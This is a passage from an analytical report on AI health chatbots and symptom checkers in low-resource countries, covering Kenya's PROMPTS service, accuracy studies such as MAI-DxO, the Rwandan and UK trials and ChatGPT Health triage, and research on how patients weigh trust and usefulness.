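Kenya's PROMPTS is the clearest case of a service reaching many people. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit, began by texting pregnant women reminders of their appointments. The women unexpectedly wrote back to ask whether avocados were safe or swelling was normal. In NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), Jacaranda's director of technology recalls fewer than 100 questions a day when he joined. The service now receives 15,000 a day. It was receiving about 12,000 a day in February 2025, according to *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence* from IDRC, a Canadian public body that helped fund the work.

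At first, nurses answered every message. Software now answers routine questions and passes about 7% of messages to a nurse as possibly urgent. With 15,000 messages a day, that is about 1,050 for a team of 18 nurses, who also check the automatic replies. If the nurses still answered everything, each would have to answer more than 800 messages a day.

A health worker typically signs a woman up for PROMPTS at her first antenatal appointment, so she doesn't have to find the service herself or install anything. The messages are free to her and work on any phone. She can write in English, Swahili or Sheng, a Nairobi blend of the two, and IDRC counts seven African languages in all.

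PROMPTS also sends women messages about what to expect as their pregnancies progress, so they don't have to start the conversation. This may matter as much as using text messaging, since the service's first questions came from women answering a reminder, while most of the women in Lahore never started a conversation.

The totals don't show how many women never ask a question, though. NPR gives an estimate of 700,000 users a year, so 15,000 questions a day averages about eight per user a year. The total would be the same if four in five users asked nothing and the rest sent about three messages a month, so PROMPTS could have as many silent women as the Lahore chatbot. Growth in the daily count reflects expansion to more clinics and counties as well as any increase in how much each woman asks.

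PROMPTS differs from a chatbot that only answers questions because a user who never writes back may still benefit from reading its messages. Counting users can't establish whether the messages change what she does, but a trial has tested this.

### Do the better-off come first?

Critics worry that AI health tools will mostly help people who already have the best access to care. According to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), people without internet access are more likely to be poor, rural, female, disabled or less educated. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues warn that careless chatbot projects could widen inequities in access to care. A tool could improve average access while leaving the poorest further behind, especially if a health ministry then spent less on clinics or home visits.

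There is strong evidence that phone prices and internet access favour richer, urban people, but weaker evidence about who uses the tools. Obiajunwa and colleagues didn't test whether women with more education were more likely to use AI, and none of the four pilots compared its users with people it didn't reach. In the Lahore study, a woman could own a smartphone and still have less say over its use than a poorer woman who lived alone, which suggests that wealth is only part of the problem.

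Supporters can reply that better design avoids much of the bias. A free text service needs only a basic phone, and roughly twice as many women in sub-Saharan Africa have one as use mobile internet. Enrolment at a clinic helps women who would never look for an app. PROMPTS also recruits through public clinics, so richer women who go to private ones are probably under-represented. The same message may also be more useful to a poorer woman. Someone with a doctor nearby can ask the doctor, while a woman in a remote village may learn from PROMPTS whether she needs to make a long trip to hospital.

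That is a good argument about who could join, but it doesn't show who did. NPR and IDRC report how many women use PROMPTS, but don't compare their incomes or schooling with those of other pregnant women. In sub-Saharan Africa, 28% of women have no phone, and they are presumably among the poorest. IDRC notes that enrolled women often pass on what they learn to friends and neighbours who don't get the messages. That surely helps with general advice on diet or weaning, but it won't help someone who starts bleeding at night.

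Enrolling women at clinics also excludes those who never visit one. In a district with few clinicians, they may need advice most. Hameed and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their study, which recruited only from hospitals. Smisha Agarwal of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions, and enrolment through clinics is one reason to think she is right. Community health workers could enrol women at home in Kenya, but Tanzania has too few of them.

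The reply to the critics therefore holds best for women who already attend a public clinic and own a basic phone. Clinic records leave out women who never attend, so researchers would need to survey households across the counties PROMPTS serves to find out whether it reaches poorer women as often as richer ones.

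## Whether users get correct advice

Researchers have measured the accuracy of medical AI in three ways. Some give a model a complete written case and check its diagnosis. Some collect questions in one country and have local doctors grade the model's answers. A few have an untrained person use a chatbot and check what that person concludes. People often quote these results interchangeably, but a model can do very well on written cases while its users do no better than people with a search engine. The argument for giving these tools to patients depends on whether users end up with correct advice.

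### Solving a difficult case

The highest scores belong to Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a program that makes a language model play a panel of doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests to tell them apart, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results of Microsoft's study, which *Science* published in October 2026. On 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians who could consult textbooks and online references scored 36%, and those who couldn't scored 22%. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

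Microsoft's diagnostic AI system performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. OpenAI has since released newer models, so a system built today would probably score higher.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which each case opens with two or three sentences. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has fever, respiratory failure, shadows on his lung images and a blood test result. The AI system MAI-DxO, or a physician, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model with the full case file answers. It reveals only what the question covers,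 refuses vague requests, and makes up a plausible result if the file doesn't include the test. Another model grades the final diagnosis.

No patient takes part in the test, which limits what the scores mean for someone typing a few words into a phone. The model with the case file answers accurately and in clinical language, whereas a patient may forget when a fever started. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, made a similar complaint about older multiple-choice tests in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO has to request its information, which is a real advance on those tests, but that information comes from a file that a hospital team has already compiled.

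MAI-DxO can also order any test. In the 2025 version, even a lower-cost setting used about $2,400 of tests and visits per case at US prices. A clinic with a thermometer, a blood pressure cuff and some malaria kits could do few of those tests. The journal's cases also include no one who is healthy or has a minor complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A tool that often mistook minor illnesses for rare diseases would send many people on unnecessary journeys.

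Patients also tend to consult a tool early, when there is little information and a good answer is a list of plausible causes. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a Harvard-led study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible causes.

Still, MAI-DxO shows one skill in the simulation that patients need from a tool, which is asking the right question. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, considered poisons inside the hospital, asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Microsoft next plans to try the system on real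 patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. That trial will show whether the system can ask such questions of people who are frightened, in pain or vague, but not how well it works in places without a hospital.

### Questions from Rwandan villages

A common worry is that models trained mostly on text from rich countries will give poor advice elsewhere. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, using questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. The workers each attended a one-day workshop on how to describe a case: the patient's symptoms, any relevant history, what they thought was wrong, what they did about it and their question. They then spent three weeks recording questions by voice in Kinyarwanda, on smartphones that the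 project supplied. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions because they were incomplete, inaudible or badly structured.

Rwandan general practitioners (GPs) and senior nurses wrote answers to the rest, as did five models: Google's Gemini-2 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, and Meditron-70B, an open model built for medicine. Six senior Rwandan doctors then graded the answers to about 500 questions drawn at random. They gave marks out of five on 11 measures:

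- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- accuracy of the facts
- logical reasoning
- absence of irrelevant material
- absence of important omissions
- how severe any harm from following the answer could be
- how likely that harm would be
- clarity
- fit with local conditions in Rwanda
- freedom from demographic bias

Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48. Every model scored higher than the local clinicians on every measure. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the GPs on average, with leads ranging from 0.38 to 1.10 points across the measures.

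General-purpose models did well in Rwanda without any adjustment, according to Rwandan doctors whose grading criteria included local conditions. The recalibration that Hussain, Bresnahan and Zhuang call for may still be needed for a symptom checker that uses German disease rates.

The clinicians may have lost some marks for brevity. Rutunda and colleagues note that the graders seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers. GPs scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for not leaving things out, as would be expected if busy doctors wrote short replies. Whether a longer answer is better depends on the reader. A trained health worker can use a page of detail, but a woman reading on a small screen may struggle with it, as early users of the Nigerian coach Kem did.

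An average mark of 4.49 also doesn't mean that 90% of the answers were right, and one dangerous answer among a hundred good ones would barely lower it.

The four models that gave usable answers in Kinyarwanda scored 0.15 points lower than in English, but still well above the clinicians. Meditron's output was unusable. The drop would probably be larger for someone who speaks her question, because linguists listened to the recordings and corrected the automatic transcripts before they were given to the models. Linguists also corrected the machine translations. They left only 586 of the first 2,784 translated questions unchanged, compared with 2,711 of roughly 2,800 after the team switched to GPT-4o for translation.

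An answer from a model cost about a third of a US cent in English and just under half a cent in Kinyarwanda, because the models need more tokens to express the same meaning in Kinyarwanda. The project paid GPs $5.43 an answer and nurses $3.80, though Rutunda and colleagues think consulting fees inflated these rates. Checking the models' answers would cost far more than generating them. If each of Rwanda's 60,000 or so community health workers asked one question every working day, having a doctor check the replies would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the graders earned.

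Newer models have surpassed all five, so the answers have probably improved. The questions are a bigger obstacle to applying the result to patients. Trained workers wrote them, with instructions to include essentials such as the patient's age and sex, and nurses then removed more than a fifth. The study is therefore a good test of how the models answer well-formed questions in a Rwandan setting, but patients using a phone have no such training, and nobody removes their incomplete messages.

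### What untrained users got

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most relevant to whether patients get correct advice. It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the right next step for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions a person ought to consider.

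Participants imagined themselves as the patient. They were randomly assigned to discuss the case with GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, often the National Health Service (NHS) website. Everyone then chose a next step and named the conditions that led them to choose it.

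Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios to the models directly, with no human in between:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Model alone picks the right next step | 65% | 49% | 56% |

After talking with a chatbot, fewer than 34.5% of participants could name a relevant condition themselves. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which would be a little under half of that group if about a third of the chatbot users did. The chatbots made no detectable difference to whether participants chose the right next step. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

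The table shows that results get worse each time information passes between the user and the model. The models named a relevant condition in more than nine out of ten cases when they had the full text, but in only about seven out of ten when a person described the case. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see why. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

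About half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition did not write it down. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Participants chose among them barely better than chance, and 39% of the conditions they wrote down were correct. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models caused some of the failures. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In one conversation, a model advised a user in Britain to call part of a US phone number and also the Australian emergency line.

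It is unclear how much of this carries over to a district with few clinicians. Participants were only reading about an illness. They might have been more careful than real patients because they had no pain, fear or sick child to distract them, or less careful because nothing was at stake. Someone who is ill can also check her own body when the chatbot asks a question. The control group had a good free website in their own language, written for their own health service. A Ugandan farmer without the chatbot may have only a drug seller, so the same tool could help him more than it helped the British participants. But he may also type less, in a second language, and make more of the mistakes that Bean and colleagues saw.

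In the earlier example of 1,000 women, 70% of those the tool reached got correct advice, and 176 ended up with good care. If 43% had got correct advice instead, as in the British trial, about 108 would have ended up with good care. If the women would have chosen equally well without the tool, none of those 108 would have got good care because of it. This comparison is rough, since every woman in the example needed a clinic and some of the British scenarios called for staying at home.

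Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer models would do better on medical tests but doubt that users would gain as much. As some evidence for this, they found little relationship between a model's scores on medical exam questions and how well its users did on the same topics. On some topics, a model scored over 80% and its users under 20%.

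The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients picked the right next step 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much better than the real people. The scenarios that the simulated patients found easy also didn't match the ones that people found easy. This is a reason to be cautious about MAI-DxO's scores too, because a language model also plays the patient there.

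However, these breakdowns look fixable with better models and better design. A model that reliably asks for missing details would recover much of what users leave out, and MAI-DxO does this well. A reply that ends with one clear instruction would spare the user from choosing among several diseases. The Chinese P&P Care trial instead used video lessons to teach the users. Training the model seems more promising, because it only has to be done once.

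People don't seem to notice when a chatbot hasn't helped them. Participants who used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing a next step, yet they were more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions.

### The question that changes the advice

In two of the conversations that Bean and colleagues published, participants consulted GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

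The missing word explains the difference, but the advice was still wrong. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is an emergency too, so the shorter message included enough to rule out staying at home. To resolve any doubt, GPT-4o could have asked whether the pain had built up over hours or started suddenly.

When a message is vaguer, correct advice depends on whether the tool asks a follow-up question. Suppose a woman writes, "I have a bad headache. What can I take?" The usual answer is paracetamol, water and rest, which is correct for most people. But it is wrong if she is seven months pregnant, because a severe headache late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a high blood pressure disorder that can cause fits and death. She may not mention the pregnancy because she sees no connection.

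Say that 1,000 women of childbearing age send that message. These numbers are made up. One hundred are in the second half of pregnancy or have just given birth, and ten of those have dangerously high blood pressure. Nobody else in the 1,000 needs urgent care. The service has three options:

| What the tool does | Women in danger it sends to a clinic | Other women it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol and rest to everyone | 0 | 0 |
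| Tells everyone to go to a clinic | 10 | 990 |
| Asks "Are you more than five months pregnant, or have you given birth in the last six weeks?" and sends those who say yes | 10 | 90 |

Asking one question identifies all ten women and saves 900 others the journey. The 90 who turn out to be fine will have had their blood pressure taken, which needs only a cuff and is worth doing in late pregnancy anyway. A real service would miss a few women because some would answer wrongly or not at all, particularly if they haven't told their family about the pregnancy and someone else reads their phone.

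The question is useful because the answer changes what the woman should do. "Can you tell me more?" would probably have got a longer description of the headache. Symptom checkers such as Ada already choose their questions this way, which is a strength of that older design. A free-text chatbot can do the same if its developers test it for this on messages as short and muddled as those real users send.

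### Emergencies that a chatbot misses

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated it on 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses.

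ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the cases that clinicians classed as emergencies. It recognised stroke and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without prompt insulin, to get seen within 24 to 48 hours. It gave the same advice to patients whose breathing was about to fail. It also did badly on non-urgent cases, and did best on those in between.

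The tool missed emergencies that looked manageable. A tool is most useful in those cases, because many people would recognise a drooping face or a swollen throat as an emergency without help.

In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation changed were about 12 times as high when friends or family played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 37, but even the low end is large. In households like those of the Lahore women, where in-laws monitor the phone, a chatbot whose advice changes when a relative is dismissive will tend to confirm whatever the family has already decided.

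Safety messages for people with suicidal thoughts were also inconsistent. They appeared more often when the patient described no method than when the patient described one, although having a method in mind usually indicates greater danger. The patient's race, gender and barriers to care had no clear effect, but the test was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

The 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss. The 960 responses come from only 60 underlying cases. If 15 of the 60 were emergencies, for example, the figure would depend on how the tool handled 15 conditions, and a different choice of conditions could change it a lot. Clinicians wrote the descriptions, which were probably more complete than a patient's would be, so the tool would probably miss more emergencies with patients' own descriptions. However, a real patient who gets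 worse can write again an hour later, which would reduce the number missed. The rate also doesn't measure what the same people would have done without the tool. In the British trial, people without a chatbot underrated urgency too.

Even so, the result fits a pattern in Bean and colleagues' figures. Their three models, working alone, named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average but picked the right next step only 56% of the time. Most of the impressive scores are for naming diseases, which is a different skill from judging how long a patient can safely wait. That judgement matters far more to a patient deciding whether to borrow the bus fare to a clinic.

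### The Tanzanian trial of a Swahili app

The study that comes closest to testing a patient's own use of an AI tool in a poorer country used Ada's Swahili app at Mbagala Rangi Tatu, a busy district hospital in Dar es Salaam, in 2021. It was the first of the two AFYA studies by Ada Health and Muhimbili University. The second was the study of clinical officers by Schmude and colleagues.

A trial registration republished on the website Syfrah (2021) describes a plan to enrol 109 people from the hospital's waiting room. Some would answer the app's questions themselves, while others would have a health worker ask the questions and enter their replies. Every patient would then see the hospital's usual clinician and a separate study doctor. A panel of experts would agree on the best list of diagnoses for each patient, and the team would judge the app, the clinician and the study doctor against it.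 The team would also score the app's advice on how urgently patients needed care.

That comparison would measure the loss that Bean and colleagues found in Britain. If the app did well when a health worker entered the answers but badly when patients entered their own, the problem would be in the exchange between patient and app, not in the app's medical knowledge.

The registration, last updated in May 2022, lists two published protocols but no results, and no results paper appears to have followed. Studies can go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as staff leaving or money running out, so the missing results aren't evidence that the app failed. But Ada Health's claims for the Swahili app lack the support that its own study should have provided.

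Without those results, the best available figures are for symptom checkers in general. Schmude and colleagues, most of whom worked for Ada Health, cite a comparison of 12 of them. On average, the symptom checkers listed the correct condition first 38% of the time and gave the right urgency advice 58% of the time. Ada's app did best at listing the correct condition first, at 72%, but came third on urgency advice, at 64% compared with 90% for the best app. The figures are several years old, and Schmude and colleagues warn against assuming that accuracy in rich countries will hold in poorer ones.

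The Dar es Salaam results would also have had gaps. The plan excluded people who couldn't complete the assessment, including those who couldn't read, and anyone so ill that they needed immediate treatment. It included only people who had already reached a hospital, so the study would still have missed those seeking advice at home.

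## Usefulness, trust and how people weigh them

Whether a patient acts on an AI tool's answer depends on how much she trusts the tool, how much it helps her, what she could do instead and how bad a mistake would be. Surveys tend to ask about trust, but because of the other factors she can sensibly follow a tool she barely trusts or ignore one she trusts completely.

### Usefulness, trust, reliance and calibration

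Perceived usefulness is a concept from the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people adopt some computer systems at work and reject others. Davis defined it as a person's belief that using a system would improve her job performance. This belief and how easy she thinks the system is to use help predict whether she will adopt it. Health researchers have extended the model to tasks outside work. A patient finds a health tool useful if she thinks it helps her do what she wants, such as decide whether a cough needs a clinic visit.

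Many researchers who study trust start from a 1995 article by Roger Mayer, James Davis (not the Davis of the acceptance model) and David Schoorman, which defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to control them. Trust rests on three beliefs about the other party: that it is competent at the task (ability), that it wants what is good for the person trusting it (benevolence), and that it keeps to principles that person accepts (integrity). Ding and Wang, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, measured Chinese patients' trust in their physicians using nearly the same three beliefs.

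A chatbot has no intentions, so only ability describes the software, while benevolence and integrity describe whoever runs it. A more accurate model would not reassure a user who worries that the company sells her questions to advertisers, or that a chain of clinics built the app to bring in more patients.

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See, who studied how people work with automated machines, distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that harder and more uncertain tasks changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

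Each of these can exist without the others. Take a mother whose child has a fever at two in the morning:

- She asks a chatbot what "convulsion" means and gets a clear answer, though she would never let it choose a medicine. It is useful to her and she doesn't trust it.
- She follows its advice on fluids, with serious doubts, because nobody else is awake. She relies on it without trusting it.
- She believes its warning that the child needs a hospital tonight but has no transport. She trusts it and can't rely on it.
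- Her neighbour thinks the chatbot is excellent and never opens it, because her sister is a nurse. She trusts it and has no use for it.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a tool matches its accuracy. If a father thinks a chatbot is right about half the time, and it is, his trust is well calibrated even if he ignores everything it tells him.

### A rule for following advice

A little arithmetic shows how these fit together. Suppose that following correct advice is worth B to the patient, that following wrong advice costs her H, and that whatever she would otherwise do is worth u on the same scale. If the advice has a chance p of being right, following it is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. She should follow it when that is more than u, which rearranges to:

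p > (u + H) / (B + H)

Suppose that following the tool's advice brings a benefit, B, of 10 if the advice is right and a harm, H, of 5 if it is wrong. A woman half an hour from a decent free clinic has a good alternative, so say its value, u, is 6. She should follow the tool only if it has more than an 11 in 15 chance of being right, or 73%. For a woman with no clinic in reach and nobody to ask, u is 0 and the threshold is 5 in 15, or 33%.

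If both women have a tool that is right 60% of the time, following it is worth 4 to each (6 from the right answers minus 2 from the wrong ones). The woman near the clinic loses 2 by following the tool instead of going to the clinic, which is worth 6, while the remote woman gains 4. Scarcity lowers the trust the remote woman needs, but the tool is still wrong for 40 users in every 100 in both places.

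Scarcity can also push the threshold back up. Near a clinic, someone may notice the mistake and correct it. If nobody corrects it for the remote woman and the harm to her is therefore 15, her threshold rises from 33% to 60%, and a tool that is right 60% of the time gives her no net benefit on average.

In *Access before literacy*, a commentary without new data, Saad and Yudkin (2026) argue that tools should be judged against what users would really do without them. Where professional care is out of reach, they write, the comparison is between AI and nothing. That seems right as a principle, but the alternative is seldom worth exactly zero. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, people chose the right next step about 43% of the time whether or not they had a chatbot. An unaided guess that good is worth about 1.5 on the scale used here, so the tool's advice would need better than a 43%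 chance of being right to improve on it. The alternative can also be worth less than zero. If a drug seller usually sells a patient the wrong tablets, u might be −2, and advice with better than a 20% chance of being right is an improvement.

The same figures show why two well-informed people can disagree about how useful a tool is. A tool that is right 80% of the time is worth 7 to either woman if she follows it, but that is a gain of 1 for the woman near the clinic and 7 for the remote woman.

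### Where the rule fails

To decide how far to trust a health tool, a patient needs to know how likely it is to be right about her question, and she almost never does. Accuracy varies by condition, so a tool's average can be misleading. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes but underrated the seriousness of diabetic ketoacidosis, and a user could not tell from the reply whether it had judged her condition correctly. Experience is not a reliable guide either, because most coughs and many fevers go away whatever anyone does, and a chatbot that told everyone to rest would look reliable for years.

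Using a single value for H is another simplification, since wrong advice to go to a clinic usually wastes a day and a bus fare, while wrong advice to stay at home can kill. As rough values, H might be 2 for a needless trip to hospital and 100 for wrongly staying at home. A woman who was planning to wait should then follow advice to go to hospital if there is even a 17% chance that it is right. A woman who was planning to go to the clinic should follow advice to stay at home only if it is at least 96% likely to be right. Sensible users would therefore believe alarming advice far more readily than reassuring advice from the same tool.

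Fear can make people act on a warning too readily or not readily enough. A terrified parent may act on any warning, while someone who expects a nurse to shout at her may discount a good one. If the remote woman feels losses twice as strongly as gains, H is in effect 10 and her threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

Finally, the rule applies only once she has the answer, so it leaves out the burden of consulting the tool. She pays for data, spends time typing and perhaps has to ask her husband for the phone. For the woman near the clinic, the 80% tool adds only 1, so she has no reason to use it if the burden is greater than that. This may partly explain why so few of the women in Lahore, who already had a hospital doctor, used their chatbot.

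### What people in Africa say

*Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed research on attitudes. The team, mostly from Google, surveyed 672 adults online in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa in November 2023. Between 74% and 78% said they were likely or extremely likely to trust a health intervention that used AI. About 98% expected AI in health to benefit people in their country, and 47% were at least moderately concerned about it.

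Two-thirds of respondents (66%) thought AI would empower rich countries at Africa's expense. At least 74% said they would probably trust it, so at least 40% of the sample must have held both views. They may have rated the technology's ability highly but doubted the benevolence of the people behind it.

In another part of the survey, people read a chatbot's reply to someone describing symptoms and imagined being that person. 61% judged the reply fully accurate, though they had no way to check, and 48% thought it fully answered the question. When they chose what to do next, only 5–8% said they would look for information elsewhere, which Asiedu and colleagues take as a sign of high trust. I am wary of that inference because the most popular choice was to see a doctor, nurse or other health worker (23–35%). The chatbot had recommended this, but a person who had no confidence in the chatbot would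 choose it too.

The makeup of the sample matters more than any of these points, because respondents had to have finished secondary school, read complex English "very well" and already be familiar with the term AI. About 69% had a bachelor's or master's degree, and half were in their twenties. In the Umuahia hospital, only a third of pregnant women had heard of ChatGPT or anything like it.

Asiedu and colleagues also interviewed 50 specialists in health, AI and policy for up to two hours each, and heard far more about mistrust. The specialists attributed this to colonial history, myths about AI and a lack of transparency and accountability. A Nigerian doctor said that things from the Global North are often "viewed with a lot of skepticism".

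The gap between the two groups has several possible explanations. The specialists were mostly describing other people's mistrust, while the survey respondents described their own attitudes. The interviewers also asked directly about colonialism and historical bias, which made mistrust likely to come up. The specialists may know poorer patients whom an online survey in English can't reach, or they may be attributing their own worries to the public. Asiedu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should listen to the general population as well as experts. That is fair, but their survey covered only a small, privileged part of that population.

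An experiment in the survey tested trust in an organisation's integrity. Respondents were randomly assigned to read about either an international organisation called HealthMax or a local one called HealthMax Afrique, both collecting health data to build AI tools. Of those who read about the international organisation, 56% rated privacy concerns as high or very high, compared with 46% of those who read about the local one. Ratings of exploitation and colonialism did not differ significantly.

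The clinicians among the specialists came closest to applying the decision rule. When asked about an imaginary foreign diagnostic tool with three known flaws, nine of them said its poorer results for African Americans would affect their decision most, because they thought their own patients were similar. A Ghanaian doctor would use such a tool only for routine cases, where a wrong diagnosis would do less harm, which means a lower H and so a lower threshold.

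*Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes* (2026) reports similar views on maternal, sexual and reproductive health, gathered from 59 people through a round table, interviews, a focus group and workshops between 2022 and 2025. Participants considered it essential to build trust among health workers, patients and communities, and to deal with differences of language and culture. They also described a widespread lack of understanding of AI among health workers and the public.

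Very few of the 59 participants were there as patients. Those taking part included professors, researchers, charity managers, health entrepreneurs and a venture capitalist. The focus group was seven members of a Ugandan institute's community advisory board, who heard a 45-minute talk about AI before the discussion. The research team noticed that participants resembled its own members in age, education and exposure to AI, and invited younger people to later sessions. The study is therefore good evidence of what professionals think patients need before they trust a tool, but weak evidence of what patients themselves think.

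### Using a tool without trusting it

Much of the evidence from richer countries concerns people who use AI while doubting it. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, watched 27 people aged 19 to 80 search for health information in 2024 and asked them to think aloud. Each person researched whether St John's wort, a herbal remedy, treats depression, and then a question of their own, such as whether a jellyfish sting needed a hospital visit.

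Participants often used ChatGPT despite worrying about its sources and bias. They liked its speed and clarity, and used it to summarise complicated subjects or find better search terms. How serious the problem was also affected which tool they chose. Wardle and colleagues conclude that usefulness, as well as trust, influences which tools people choose.

The researchers had asked everyone to try Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa, so the sessions are better evidence of why people valued each tool than of which one they would use at home. An unreliable first answer also matters less when people can easily check another source, as these participants could. That is harder for someone with a small data bundle and one chatbot on WhatsApp.

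A national poll by West Health (2026), an American non-profit, and the pollster Gallup found a similar pattern. They surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, and one in four had used AI for health information or advice. Only about a third of recent users trusted its accuracy, while 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

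Stated worries also predict behaviour poorly. In a March poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, 77% of respondents worried about privacy, yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded medical information to it.

Wang, RW and colleagues (2026) reviewed 286 studies in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. In surveys, people were very willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis, while participants in experiments said they would follow a chatbot's advice less closely than a physician's. The surveys and experiments involved different people, so the comparison is loose, but one person could reasonably give both answers. Asking a chatbot takes a minute and commits the patient to nothing, whereas following its advice means taking tablets or staying at home, and the patient bears the consequences if the advice is wrong.

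The comparison with a physician is also the wrong one for most people in a low-resource district. It would be more useful to know whether they follow a chatbot's advice more or less closely than advice from a drug seller or a mother-in-law, but none of the studies that Wang and colleagues describe on this point made that comparison.

The same review mentions research in which people trusted chatbots about as much as search engines but were less likely to check or act on what the chatbots told them. Both behaviors make sense if people were only curious, even though checking less suggests too much trust and acting less suggests too little. Trust scores alone are not enough to tell whether people were only curious.

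### Checking advice in Saudi Arabia

Some patients use chatbots to check health information from other sources. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026) reports a survey of 475 Saudi adults with diabetes or high blood pressure. Respondents received health messages mostly through WhatsApp, and 55% agreed that they used a chatbot to verify what they saw online. About 61% agreed that the chatbot made them rely less on unverified advice from informal sources.

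People rated the statement "I trust the medical information provided by the AI physician chatbot" 3.29 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating for being comfortable with the chatbot's guidance alongside professional care was 3.86. The lowest average, 3.10, was for whether the chatbot helped them decide when they could look after themselves and when they needed a professional.

That last score concerns the decision that matters most to a patient far from a clinic, and chatbots do worst on that decision when researchers test them. These patients may have noticed the weakness, in which case their trust was fairly well calibrated. Or they may have had a doctor for that question and never needed to ask the chatbot.

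People who found the chatbot more useful for checking information also tended to trust it more (standardised coefficient 0.39). Alzghaibi suggests that trust grows out of the experience of checking, contrary to the usual assumption that people must trust a tool before they take it up. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether checking builds trust or whether people who already trust chatbots think them good at checking.

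Alzghaibi recruited participants from five WhatsApp groups and a Facebook group for people with chronic illness, and about 86% had university-level education. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country with a national health app and a telephone advice line. Patients there can use a chatbot for a second opinion because they can get a first opinion from a clinician.

### Acceptance where care is scarce

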